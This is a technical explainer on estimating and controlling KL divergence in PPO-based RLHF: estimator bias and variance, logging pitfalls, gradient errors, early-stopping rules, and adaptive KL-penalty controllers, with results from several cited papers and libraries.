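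All three estimators also assume that the old policy sampled the tokens from exactly the probabilities in the formula, but the tokens may come from a different distribution. The estimators can be unbiased only if the new policy does not depend on the sampled tokens, but PPO trains the new policy on those tokens. After two epochs in one of Hugging Face's tests, the mean log-ratio was 0.0081 and the mean ratio was 1.0106, which gives −0.0081 for k1 and 0.0025 for k3. Training on the same tokens might explain part of this gap, but so might sampling noise.

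### Averaging over the whole vocabulary

When both full distributions are available, the program can remove much of the noise. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, keep the sampled text as the context at each position but replace the sampled token's log-ratio with its exact average over the vocabulary:

estimate = Σ over positions of Σ over tokens a of old(a) · log(old(a)/new(a))

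This is called a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, after a theorem in statistics that guarantees the averaging can't increase the variance. The estimator is unbiased, and it is never negative because it is a sum of exact KL divergences. Some noise remains because the estimate still depends on which contexts the old policy sampled.

Summing over the whole vocabulary adds little computation. The model already does work proportional to the vocabulary size times the width of its last hidden layer to produce the logits, and the sum adds work proportional only to the vocabulary size. Memory is a bigger problem when one of the distributions belongs to the old policy, because the program must either store that distribution or run a saved copy of the old policy again. Some methods that drop tokens where the policy has moved too far reduce the work by summing over only part of the vocabulary.

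Amini and colleagues tested the estimator on a version of GPT-2 trained to write positive film reviews, measuring its divergence from the same model before that training. They sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The table gives the average over prompts, in nats per response, when each estimate uses one response per prompt.

| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 |
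| k3 on whole responses | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| k1 plus the best multiple of (ratio − 1) | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 6.76 | 0.11 |

The standard deviation falls by about 30% from k1 to the Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which roughly halves the variance and so has about the same effect as doubling the number of responses. k3 does badly here because the ratio for a whole response is a product of many token ratios and can become enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low mean to numerical instability. The approximate KL in logs is normally computed by applying the estimators to single tokens of two policies that are close together, where the ratios are much less extreme.

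The Rao–Blackwellised estimator also improved training when the team used it to compute the gradient of the reference penalty. They trained 18 models with each estimator at different penalty strengths. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% were trained with the Rao–Blackwellised estimator. The models were small and the task was simple, so it is uncertain how much a current model would benefit.

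### Why logged numbers are hard to compare

Two programs can log different KL values for the same update. Early-stopping rules compare the logged value with a fixed threshold, so a threshold copied from another program may be far too strict or too loose.

KL depends on the direction in which it is measured. When the dominant token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, KL is 0.181 nats from old to new and 0.429 from new to old. Averaging r · log r − (r − 1) over tokens from the old policy, where r is the new probability divided by the old, estimates the second direction. In PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, the order of the two arguments sets the direction. According to its documentation, if the tokens come from any other source, the result is still a non-negative divergence but no longer estimates KL in either direction. If the sampler and trainer assign different probabilities, developers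 also have to choose which set counts as the old policy.

When a program sums over a response, the result depends on the response's length. A mean of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens. Padding, the filler that brings shorter responses up to a common length, can distort both the sum and the mean. Suppose a response has 20 real tokens with 0.02 nats each and 33 padding tokens. The correct mean is 0.02, but a program that sets the padding positions to zero and still divides by 53 reports 0.0075. If the program doesn't mask the padding, it adds log-ratios for tokens the policy never chose.

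Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 divides all logits by 0.7, which makes likely tokens even likelier. In the first section's three-token vocabulary, the update changes the probabilities from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the KL is 0.021 nats at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the same change in logits gives 0.040 nats. The program should therefore apply the sampling temperature when it computes log-probabilities. In an informal test without this scaling, Hugging Face found that KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

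Logs also mix up the distances from the old policy and the reference model. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for PPO in its TRL training library, lists both:

- `objective/kl` is the divergence between the current policy and the reference model.
- `policy/approxkl_avg` is the approximate divergence between consecutive policies.

The average over an iteration can also understate the final distance. Programs commonly calculate approximate KL from the same forward pass as the loss, before the gradient step. With four steps, the readings might be 0, 0.002, 0.006 and 0.012. Their average is 0.005, less than half the last reading, and none of them includes the effect of the fourth step. With a single step per batch, the reading is always zero apart from numerical differences, however far that step moves the policy.

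### Clip fraction, extreme ratios and entropy

A mean over thousands of tokens can hide large changes in the probabilities of a few. Suppose 10 tokens out of 10,000 have a ratio of 10 and the rest have a ratio of 1. The mean of k2 is then 0.0027 nats, which looks like a small update.

Hugging Face published measurements that show this on a smaller scale. The team compared two versions of the Adam optimiser on the same responses to find out why their reproduction behaved differently from the original code.

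| Reading | Original code's Adam | PyTorch's Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL | 0.00037 | 0.0024 |
| Clip fraction | 0.46% | 2.0% |
| Mean ratio | 1.005 | 1.011 |
| Variance of the ratio | 0.00077 | 0.0054 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 |

The approximate KL here is k2, because it equals half the mean squared log-ratio in the same log. Its average is 0.0024, which would correspond to ratios of about 0.93 or 1.07 if every token had moved equally far. The token with the smallest ratio lost 60% of its probability, so its k2 is 0.42, about 176 times the average. Another token's probability rose by 81%.

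Clip fraction is the share of tokens on which clipping is active, so a token with a ratio of 1.21 counts as much as one with a ratio of 20. The largest and smallest ratios show how far the most extreme token probabilities have moved, but each depends on a single token and so varies a lot between batches. They also tend to be more extreme in larger batches because there are more tokens.

The mean ratio is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. Over the old policy's tokens, the ratio averages 1 in theory regardless of the size of the update, so a mean near 1 is not evidence of a small update. Hugging Face advises that the mean should stay around 1, and values such as 2 or 0.1 do indicate a serious problem. The variance of the ratio is more useful because, for small changes, it is about twice the KL divergence. In the table, half the variance is 0.0004 and 0.0027, close to the two approximate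 KL readings.

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the vocabulary. A steady fall means the policy is becoming more predictable, which can happen over many iterations even if the KL divergence at each one is small. Entropy cannot replace KL, because a policy can move without changing its entropy. If two tokens swap probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the entropy stays the same, but the KL is 0.08 nats.

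TRL logs two entropies that are not interchangeable. `objective/entropy` sums the negative log-probabilities of each response's sampled tokens before the update, so it grows with response length. `policy/entropy_avg` is computed from the full next-token distribution during the update. Clip fraction, entropy and the other metrics are most useful together, because each can look normal while another shows a problem.

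### A good estimate can give the wrong gradient

Some programs also use these estimators to penalise distance from the reference model. For this use, the penalty must both have an accurate value and change the policy in the right direction.

The intended penalty is usually KL(policy ‖ reference), estimated from the policy's own tokens. Changing the weights affects it in two ways: it changes the log-ratio of each token, and it changes how often the policy samples that token. If a program puts the estimator directly into the loss, automatic differentiation accounts only for the first effect. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what each estimator then does on average:

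- k1 gives a gradient of zero, so it adds noise and no penalty.
- k2 gives the correct gradient, even though its value is biased.
- k3 gives the gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy), the opposite direction.

The reference model is fixed, so the gradient of k1 is ∇log policy(token). Its average over the policy's tokens is the sum of policy(token) · ∇log policy(token), which is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the average gradient of k1 is zero.

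PPO-based RLHF usually subtracts the KL estimate from the reward instead, treating the estimate as a constant. Training then makes tokens with a large penalty less likely. With this method, k1 gives the correct gradient but k3 does not.

In a toy example, the policy assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two tokens, and the reference model assigns 0.5 to each. The correct gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the first token's logit is 0.222. The table compares this value with the average gradient from each of five methods. It also gives results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models with four of the five.

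| Estimator and position | Average gradient in the toy example | Training result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.222 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable |
| k2 in the loss | 0.222 | Not tested |
| k3 in the reward | −0.078 | Collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 0.300 | Stable |

With k3 in the reward, the gradient has the wrong sign. k3 is 0.10 for the first token and 0.58 for the second, so the penalty makes the second token even rarer, although the policy already uses it too little. Closer to the reference model, with policy probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the gradient is −0.003 instead of the correct 0.097, so the penalty does almost nothing. This plausibly explains the collapse in the experiments, though a language model has many more tokens and the effect could differ between contexts.

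Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, sampling new responses for each update. With k1 in the loss, Qwen's training was unstable at two of four penalty strengths and Llama's at three. Putting k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, also led to better scores on mathematics and science questions. The rewards came from checking answers, so the experiments do not show how the combinations behave with a learned reward model. TRL's PPO trainer subtracts its penalty from the reward and uses k1 by default, but it also offers k3, which Hugging Face describes as having lower variance. k3's values do have lower variance when the policies are close, but Shah and colleagues' results are a strong reason to keep the default.

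k3 in the loss is common in training with group-averaged rewards, and its wrong gradient often does little harm. Near the reference model, the two directions of KL are almost equal. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems and found nearly the same trade-off between reward and KL with k3 as with the correct gradient. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, starting from a much larger divergence. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, but k3 made little progress.

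A gradient computed separately at each position, even if correct for each token, omits an early token's effect on the divergence from the reference model at every later position. Tang and Munos found that including this effect reduced the KL faster in the imitation experiment. Putting the penalty in the reward can also include it, because an early token's advantage then depends on later penalties.

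A penalty on KL(old ‖ new) does not have the sampling problem. The batch is sampled from the fixed old policy, so it does not depend on the new policy's weights, and differentiating either k1 or k3 gives the correct gradient on average. k3 is less noisy at the start of an iteration. Its gradient for a token is (r − 1) · ∇log new(token), which is zero when the ratio r is 1, whereas k1 pushes up the probability of every sampled token from the first step.

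## Stopping the passes over a batch early

A program that measures approximate KL during an iteration can also act on it. If the reading passes a limit, the program abandons the remaining gradient steps and samples a new batch from the current policy. This is early stopping, and in outline it works like this:

```
for each iteration:
    sample a batch from the current policy
    store its log-probabilities as the old policy's
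    for each epoch:
        for each minibatch:
            compute the new log-probabilities and the loss
            kl = estimate of KL(old || new)
            if kl > 1.5 * target_kl:
                leave both loops
            take a gradient step
```

The check adds almost no computation. The reading is zero before the first step, so the rule always allows at least one step.

### How quickly the divergence grows

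The number of steps that fit under the KL limit depends on whether they move the policy in the same direction. For small changes, KL is about half the average squared log-ratio. If n steps each change a token's log-ratio by the same amount, the total change is n times that of one step, and the KL is n² times as large. If the changes are unrelated, they partly cancel, and KL grows only in proportion to n.

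Suppose one step produces a KL of 0.0001, the limit is 0.015, and the program is set to take sixteen steps per batch. The table gives the KL after different numbers of steps. The middle column assumes an average correlation of 0.5 between the changes from different steps.

| Steps taken | Same direction | Correlation 0.5 | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 |
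| 8 | 0.0064 | 0.0036 | 0.0008 |
| 12 | 0.0144 | 0.0078 | 0.0012 |
| 13 | 0.0169 | 0.0091 | 0.0013 |
| 16 | 0.0256 | 0.0136 | 0.0016 |

If the steps all point in the same direction, the thirteenth exceeds the limit and the program skips the last three. Steps in unrelated directions would not exceed it until the 151st. Real runs fall between these two cases. Momentum in the optimiser makes consecutive steps more alike, while clipping removes more and more tokens from the later gradients.

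Early stopping also compensates for a high learning rate. If each step is twice as large, the KL after the first step is 0.0004, and if the steps all go in the same direction, the KL passes the limit at the seventh step instead of the thirteenth. The iteration has about half as many steps, but the policy ends up about as far from where it started.

### What the libraries do

Two widely used reinforcement learning libraries, OpenAI's teaching library Spinning Up and Stable-Baselines3, apply almost the same rule. The details below come from *Source code for spinup.algos.pytorch.ppo.ppo* and *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, respectively.

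| | Spinning Up | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | On, with a target of 0.01 | Off |
| Limit | 1.5 times the target | 1.5 times the target |
| Estimator | k1 | k3 |
| Data behind each reading | The whole batch, averaged over parallel workers | The next minibatch |
| Default maximum per batch | 80 policy steps | 10 epochs |
| Value function | Always gets its 80 steps | Stops together with the policy |

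The target is the divergence the developer considers appropriate for an iteration, and the factor of 1.5 is a tolerance. OpenAI gives 0.01 and 0.05 as usual targets. Only their product affects training, so anyone copying a threshold needs to know whether it already includes the tolerance. If a limit of 0.015 is entered as a target, the actual limit becomes 0.0225.

Both programs check the limit before each gradient step, so the check reflects only the earlier steps. They keep the step that crossed the limit and skip the next. Undoing that step would require a saved copy of the weights and, with the Adam optimiser, of two running averages per weight. At four bytes per number, the copy would take up 84 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters.

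Checking after every step catches a fast-moving policy sooner than checking once per epoch, but an estimate from one minibatch is noisier. Stable-Baselines3 uses minibatches of 64 samples by default. For the bell curves in the previous section, with a true KL of 0.005, k1 on 64 samples would exceed a limit of 0.015 about 21% of the time and end the iteration unnecessarily. k3 would almost never do so. Spinning Up can use k1 more safely because it averages over 4,000 samples.

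Stable-Baselines3 logs the mean of the readings from the last epoch, which can look harmless even when the rule has just ended the iteration.

Parallel workers have to stop at the same step. If one worker left the loop while the others were waiting to average their gradients with it, training would hang. Spinning Up avoids this by averaging the KL over all workers and having each compare that average with the limit.

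Support in libraries for language models is less consistent. An older PPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library offered early stopping but left it off by default. Hugging Face set its `target_kl` to 1.0, and early stopping took effect when the KL reading exceeded that target by more than 50%, which is a limit of 1.5 nats. If the limit applied to the average per token, it would be about 600 times the larger of the two approximate KL readings from Hugging Face's optimiser comparison, and would stop only an update that had already gone badly wrong. If it applied to the sum over a 50-token response, it would be a more ordinary 0.03 nats per token.

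TRL's current PPO trainer has no early-stopping setting, so a developer who wants to stop early has to add a check. According to Hugging Face, the trainer runs four epochs by default, with one minibatch each, and logs the approximate KL.

The setting `target_kl` can have different purposes in different libraries. In verl, a library for training language models, it belongs to the adaptive penalty on the distance from the reference model. The older TRL trainer called that setting `target` and used `target_kl` for early stopping.

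### Early stopping in place of clipping

In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues removed clipping and made early stopping the main control. They first found that clipping contained the ratios poorly on Ant. With the clip range that gave the best rewards, 0.1, and a learning rate that fell steadily to zero, the largest ratio still reached about 4.5 and the smallest about 0.007. The spread widened with more epochs per batch.

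Early stopping policy optimisation (ESPO) maximises the plain surrogate for up to 20 epochs. After each epoch, it computes the average of |ratio − 1| over the sampled actions and ends the iteration if this average exceeds a threshold. The average is twice the mean total variation (TV) distance between the old and new policies, so the usual threshold of 0.25 corresponds to a mean TV of 0.125. ESPO checks after updating, so it keeps the update that crossed the threshold.

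Sun and colleagues derive the rule from a lower bound on the new policy's performance:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · [ L′(new) − C · E|ratio − 1| ], where C = Mγ/(1 − γ)

Here L′ is the average of ratio times advantage, M is the largest absolute advantage, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Unlike the 2015 theorem behind TRPO, this bound uses an average over samples rather than the largest divergence in any state, so a program can estimate it.

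But the bound cannot justify a particular threshold. The experiments used γ = 0.99, so C is 99M. Exact advantages average zero under the old policy, so L′ can be at most M · E|ratio − 1|. The bound therefore subtracts at least 99 times the predicted gain and never guarantees an improvement. Like the constant in the 2015 theorem, C is infinite without discounting. Sun and colleagues replaced the penalty with a constraint, as TRPO did, and chose the threshold by experiment.

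They compared ESPO with TRPO, standard PPO and a version of PPO that combined clipping with KL-based early stopping at a threshold of 0.01. They tuned standard PPO's clip range and gave it a falling learning rate, without which it generally failed on the harder tasks. Each method had five runs per task, and the paper reports the results as learning curves:

- ESPO beat PPO and TRPO by a large margin on Ant, Humanoid, HumanoidStandup and Walker2d. PPO levelled off after about a million time steps, while ESPO kept improving.
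- Adding KL-based early stopping to clipped PPO clearly improved it on Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup.
- ESPO did best on three harder humanoid tasks (standing, walking and running), where TRPO learned almost nothing.
- Both forms of early stopping kept the ratios in a much narrower range than clipping alone.

The second result is the best evidence for early stopping, because both versions used clipping and only one stopped early. ESPO's own results are harder to interpret, since it removes clipping and adds a stopping rule at the same time. The main comparison also lacks a version of PPO with a smaller fixed number of epochs, so some of the benefit may come from taking fewer steps rather than from deciding when to stop on each batch.

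Sun and colleagues also compared the two stopping measures without clipping. Stopping on |ratio − 1| consistently beat stopping on KL and was less sensitive to the threshold, although the paper's text and the graph's caption list different thresholds for the comparison. The text gives 0.05 as the best KL threshold. For Gaussian policies that shift equally in every state, an average |ratio − 1| of 0.25 corresponds to a KL of almost exactly 0.05, so rules with these thresholds would stop at almost the same point.

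In the experiments, though, the average |ratio − 1| was much smaller under the KL rule. A likely reason is that KL grows with the square of a small change, so a few states where the policy has changed a lot can trigger the KL rule on their own. If a tenth of the states account for all the change, KL reaches 0.05 when the average |ratio − 1| is only 0.08. The ESPO rule would let that update continue. It scored better on these robots, but it protects less against large changes in a few states.

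Sun and colleagues tried several ways of combining readings from multiple workers and found that comparing the smallest reading with the threshold worked best. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and four workers report 0.10, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.40. The average of 0.27 would end the iteration, but the minimum of 0.10 lets it continue. Using the minimum is the most permissive choice because the iteration ends only when every worker is over the threshold.

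With the same total number of samples, ESPO with one worker did better than PPO with ten on Humanoid and HumanoidStandup. It did worse on Ant, where it needed ten workers to match PPO.

### Sensitivity to the threshold

A poor threshold can remove most of the benefit. In *Universal Morphology Control via Contextual Modulation*, Xiong, Beck and Whiteson (2023) trained single policies to control 100 simulated robots with different bodies. They checked approximate KL before each minibatch and tried thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 for four methods in five environments. The 0.03 threshold was better in 13 of the 20 combinations and 0.05 was better in the other 7. Smaller values usually ended iterations too soon and larger ones let the policy move too far, and both hurt learning. They cite earlier evidence that the threshold matters from *An Empirical Investigation of Early Stopping Optimizations in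 Proximal Policy Optimization* (Dossa, Huang and colleagues, 2021) and from Sun and colleagues.

MetaMorph, the method that Xiong and colleagues built on, already had early stopping, but its threshold of 0.2 was so high that it rarely took effect. Its code also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and drew a new random pattern each time it recomputed an action's probability. This made the ratios wrong even before the first step. Yet when dropout was removed, performance dropped and the ratios spread out much further over the epochs. Dropout, though apparently a bug in this code, had been keeping the ratios stable, while early stopping had done little. Xiong and colleagues recovered similar performance without dropout by lowering the threshold to 0.03 or 0.05.

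*Proximal Policy Optimization Suffices for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to make the threshold easier to choose. It proposes a stopping rule that compares whole trajectories from the old and new policies, with a single threshold that follows a scaling law in the number of trajectory batches collected. PPO with this rule outperformed earlier policy-gradient methods on a set of simulated control tasks, and the paper concludes that many reported improvements over PPO came largely from badly tuned baselines. That is a reason to be cautious about ESPO's margin over PPO too, despite the tuning Sun and colleagues did.

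### What early stopping cannot prevent

Early stopping limits the number of steps but not their size. Suppose the KL limit is 0.015 and the first step produces a KL of 0.006. A second, equal step in the same direction raises the KL to 0.024, and the check runs only after that step. *Simple Policy Optimization* argues that early stopping has not effectively constrained the KL between the old and new policies. Sun and colleagues found that it kept the ratios well contained on four robot tasks. Both can be true, because early stopping works well when each step is small compared with the limit and poorly when one or two steps can exceed it.

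A limit on the average also misses extreme changes to a few tokens. A limit of 0.015 would not stop the update in the earlier example, in which 10 tokens out of 10,000 have a ratio of 10. When the average does exceed the limit, training stops on every token in the batch, including those whose probabilities have barely changed. Some training programs instead skip individual minibatches with very high ratios.

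The schedule determines how much data the program wastes by stopping early. If the sixteen steps in the first example are four epochs of four minibatches, stopping after thirteen still uses every response at least three times. If they are one epoch of sixteen minibatches, 19% of the responses never contribute to a gradient, although the program has already generated and scored them. With one step per batch, the rule has no effect, because the only check comes before the policy has changed.

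Stopping the passes over a batch early does not limit long-term drift from the reference model. A separate rule ends the whole run at a chosen distance from that model. Both rules compare a KL estimate with a limit, and people may call both "early stopping".

### The gap in evidence for RLHF

All of these experiments used simulated robots, and none compared RLHF runs with and without early stopping. The same arithmetic applies to language models, where a limit borrowed from robotics would probably rarely have much effect. With four steps per batch, as in the runs by Ziegler and colleagues, the rule saves a step only if the KL passes the limit by the third step. If the steps all go in the same direction and the limit is 0.015 nats, the first step alone would have to produce a KL of about 0.0017 nats.

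The threshold is also unlikely to transfer. A language model is almost certain of many of its tokens, and these add little to the average KL. If 80% of the tokens contribute nothing, a mean of 0.015 nats over all tokens is a mean of 0.075 over the rest. The same limit therefore allows larger changes at the uncertain tokens when the text is more predictable.

A newer language-model method with the same abbreviation, *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), stops generating a response once it appears to have gone wrong. This saves computation during sampling but does not limit the number of gradient steps on the finished batch, so it does not fill this gap.

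## Setting and adapting the divergence penalty

Early stopping ends an iteration once the policy has moved too far. A divergence penalty instead subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the objective. If β is too small, the policy drifts as though there were no penalty, and if it is too large, the policy barely learns. Schulman and colleagues point out that a single value rarely suits different tasks and may not suit all of one run. One solution is to choose a target divergence and adjust β automatically to reach it.

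### Two controllers with one name

People call two different controllers "adaptive KL". The PPO paper's controller measures divergence from the old policy. After the last gradient step on a batch, it doubles β if KL(old ‖ new) is more than 1.5 times the target, and halves β if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. With a target of 0.01 nats, β stays the same when the divergence is between about 0.0067 and 0.015 nats.

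The controller that Ziegler and colleagues added for language models measures the distance from the reference model:

error = clip((KL(policy ‖ reference) − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

| | PPO controller | Reference controller |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Old policy to new policy | Policy to reference model |
| Place of the penalty | Loss | Reward |
| Targets in use | 0.003 to 0.03 nats per action | 6 or 8 nats per response |
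| Largest change to β per iteration | Doubling or halving | 2% |
| Iterations to double β | 1 | About 35 |
| Iterations to raise β eightfold | 3 | About 105 |

The PPO controller changes β so fast that the starting value hardly matters, but doubling is a coarse correction. If the program fully optimised the penalised objective on every batch, KL would be roughly proportional to 1/β² for small changes, so doubling β would cut KL to a quarter. With a target of 0.01, a divergence of 0.02 would drop to 0.005, which is low enough to halve β again, and β would alternate between the two values forever. A few gradient steps per batch stop well short of that optimum, so KL responds less strongly to a change in β. Schulman and colleagues saw KL land far from the target only occasionally, and found the method not very sensitive to the factors 1.5 and 2. The adaptive penalty still scored somewhat below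 clipping in their robot tests.

Ziegler and colleagues adapted β for a different reason. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. Their controller brings such runs to the same distance, and a slow adjustment is enough for that.

The widely read guide by Hugging Face confuses the two controllers. It describes the reference controller as adjusting β based on the divergence between the current policy and the previous one, and only when that divergence is outside a target range. Both details are true of the PPO controller, but the reference controller's code, printed beside the description, has no such range, and the paper measures divergence from the original model. The description is also inconsistent with the measured KL. In Hugging Face's optimiser comparison, the larger approximate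 KL from the old policy was 0.0024 nats per token, or about 0.06 nats for a 24-token response, roughly a hundredth of the target of 6. A controller that used this KL would cut β by 2% at every iteration and bring it below a thousandth of its starting value within 342 iterations.

The code also replaces the fixed 0.1 in the formula with `n_steps / horizon`, where the horizon is 10,000. If `n_steps` is the number of responses in a batch, a batch of 1,024 gives 0.102, close to the paper's 0.1. A batch of 64 gives 0.0064, so β takes about 540 iterations to double. Doubling takes around 35,000 responses in both cases, so shrinking the batch without changing the horizon makes the controller react much more slowly per iteration.

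### A short run at a target of 6 nats

The table shows how the reference controller adjusts β from a starting value of 0.15, using the paper's factor of 0.1. The KL values are invented and rise faster than they would in a healthy run.

| Iteration | KL, nats per response | Relative error | After clipping | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.20 | 0.147 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.20 | 0.144 |
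| 3 | 3.0 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 5.4 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.140 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 12.0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.147 |

At the seventh iteration, the policy is twice as far from the reference as intended, yet β is still below its starting value. The controller responds the same way to 9 nats and 12 nats because both produce errors above the clipping limit.

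A slower start causes a different problem. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so KL starts at zero and β falls by 2% per iteration until KL reaches 4.8 nats. If that takes 100 iterations, β drops from 0.15 to 0.02, and restoring it takes at least another 102. KL normally overshoots the target because each error changes β until an opposite error reverses the change, so β reflects the history of the run as much as its current state.

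The divergence target is a sum over the whole response, so reusing it for longer responses makes it stricter per token. A target of six nats averages 0.25 nats per token over the 24-token continuations of Ziegler and colleagues, but only 0.012 over 500 tokens.

### Penalty in the reward, penalty in the loss

In RLHF, the reference penalty usually goes into the reward:

total reward = reward model's score − β · log(policy/reference)

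The program applies the log-ratio token by token and adds the score at the last token. Take the earlier example of ", he would", with GPT-2 as the reference and the changed log-probabilities as the policy. The log-ratios of policy to reference are −0.332, −0.043 and 0.635. With β = 0.15 and a score of 0.4, the three rewards are 0.050, 0.006 and 0.305. The first two tokens earn a small bonus because the policy has made them less likely than the reference did. (Hugging Face's version of this calculation adds β times the log-ratio instead of subtracting it, which would reward drift.)

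The program calculates these rewards from the old policy, before the first gradient step, and keeps them constant while the new policy changes. At the start of a run, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the first iteration has no penalty, however far its steps go. The penalty for a large step appears only in the next batch, on the tokens where the policy has drifted, so a reference penalty restrains single steps only indirectly.

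In its tests, Hugging Face trained GPT-2 XL to write text with positive sentiment, with a KL target of 6 nats. PyTorch's version of Adam took overly aggressive early steps, and in one run KL reached 17.5 nats. A controller that raises β by 2% per iteration cannot counter a jump of that size.

A penalty in the loss responds sooner than one in the reward, because the program recomputes it at every gradient step. PPO's clipping also doesn't affect it. Suppose a token has an advantage of +1.0 from the score and −0.3 from the reward penalty, and its ratio has reached 1.3, above the clipping limit. The total advantage is +0.7, so clipping zeroes the token's whole gradient, including the penalty's share. A separate penalty term in the loss would still contribute a gradient that counters the divergence.

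A reference penalty still pulls the policy towards the reference model when it is moved into the loss, so it does not limit the size of the update. A large step towards the reference model makes the penalty smaller. Only a penalty on KL(old ‖ new) grows with every move away from the old policy. Putting the reference penalty in the loss can also bring back the gradient problems described earlier, including a gradient that omits the effect of early tokens on later divergence.

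### What a value of β means

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. If a developer multiplies both β and every score by 10, the balance between reward and penalty stays the same, and after the usual normalisation of advantages, so do the updates. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model's scores to a variance of 1 on the reference model's text. Other teams adjust only the mean, so a β of 0.15 in one program may impose a weaker penalty, relative to the reward, than a β of 0.02 in another.

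For a given reward, β determines where a fully trained policy would end up. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives the best policy under a reference penalty:

best policy(response) ∝ reference(response) · exp(reward/β)

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model is correct 10% of the time.

| β | Correct answers at the optimum | KL from the reference, nats |
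|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.02 | Almost 100% | 2.30 |

Reducing β from 0.2 to 0.02 changes little here, because the policy can't do better than always being correct. The penalty's remaining effect is to preserve variety, since with any positive β the best policy keeps the reference model's proportions among the correct answers. If β is zero, a policy that repeats one correct answer scores just as well.

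A learned reward model usually has no maximum score, so some odd response may always score a little higher. A small β lets the policy move far enough from the reference model to produce it. Ziegler and colleagues report that in their sentiment task, moving further from the reference model brought higher reward but less natural text.

### Evidence on the strength of the penalty

OpenAI tested a range of values for the penalty coefficient β when training InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Human ratings were best with β at about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. This is direct evidence that a reference penalty can help with a learned reward model, though the best values are specific to that model's reward scale.

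In the same project, OpenAI tested whether a larger penalty could reverse the losses RLHF had caused on some public benchmarks, including two reading-comprehension tests. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised β as far as 2, a hundred times the default, with the penalty measuring distance from the original pretrained model. The losses remained, and the reward dropped sharply. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates did repair the losses. The larger penalty probably failed because it compares the two models only on the prompts used for reinforcement learning, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts don't exercise.

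Adaptive control has weaker support. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained a 125-million-parameter model on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, using Ziegler and colleagues' controller with a starting β of 0.05. The reward began to fall partway through training. They attribute this to the policy moving so far from the reference model that the penalty dominated the reward. PPO without any penalty reached a higher reward than their own method, but at a much larger KL divergence.

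That comparison used one seed and had no run with a fixed β, so it can't separate the effect of adapting the penalty from the effect of having one. The team also saw instability without the controller, and PPO became more stable in larger models. Slow feedback may have contributed, because each batch had 64 responses and, with a horizon of 10,000, β would have needed hundreds of iterations to catch up.

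Zhu and colleagues propose a method that needs no controller, called advantage-induced policy alignment. It uses a squared error to pull the policy's log-probabilities towards a target close to the formula above for the best policy, with the advantage in place of the reward. One fixed coefficient sets the distance, and raising it from 0.1 to 1 visibly tightened control. On a 7-billion-parameter model answering programming and other technical questions, the method earned more reward than PPO at a similar KL.

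The form of the penalty also matters. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, compared several penalties on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. In this case, they trained about 0.2% of the parameters. They included each penalty in the reward with β = 0.02. The table shows the share of 805 instructions on which language-model judges preferred the trained model to an older OpenAI model, averaged over three runs of 100 steps.

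| Penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|
| k1 | 46.7% |
| k2 | 47.1% |
| k1 with negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| None | 48.2% |
| k3 | 49.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 49.8% |

The model before reinforcement learning won 37.0%, so each of these settings captured most of the available gain. Removing the penalty did no harm, even though KL was about six times as large as with k1. The team suspects that LoRA keeps the policy near the reference model by leaving most weights unchanged. They did not have the hardware to test full fine-tuning without a penalty, so the result is weak evidence for dropping the penalty elsewhere.

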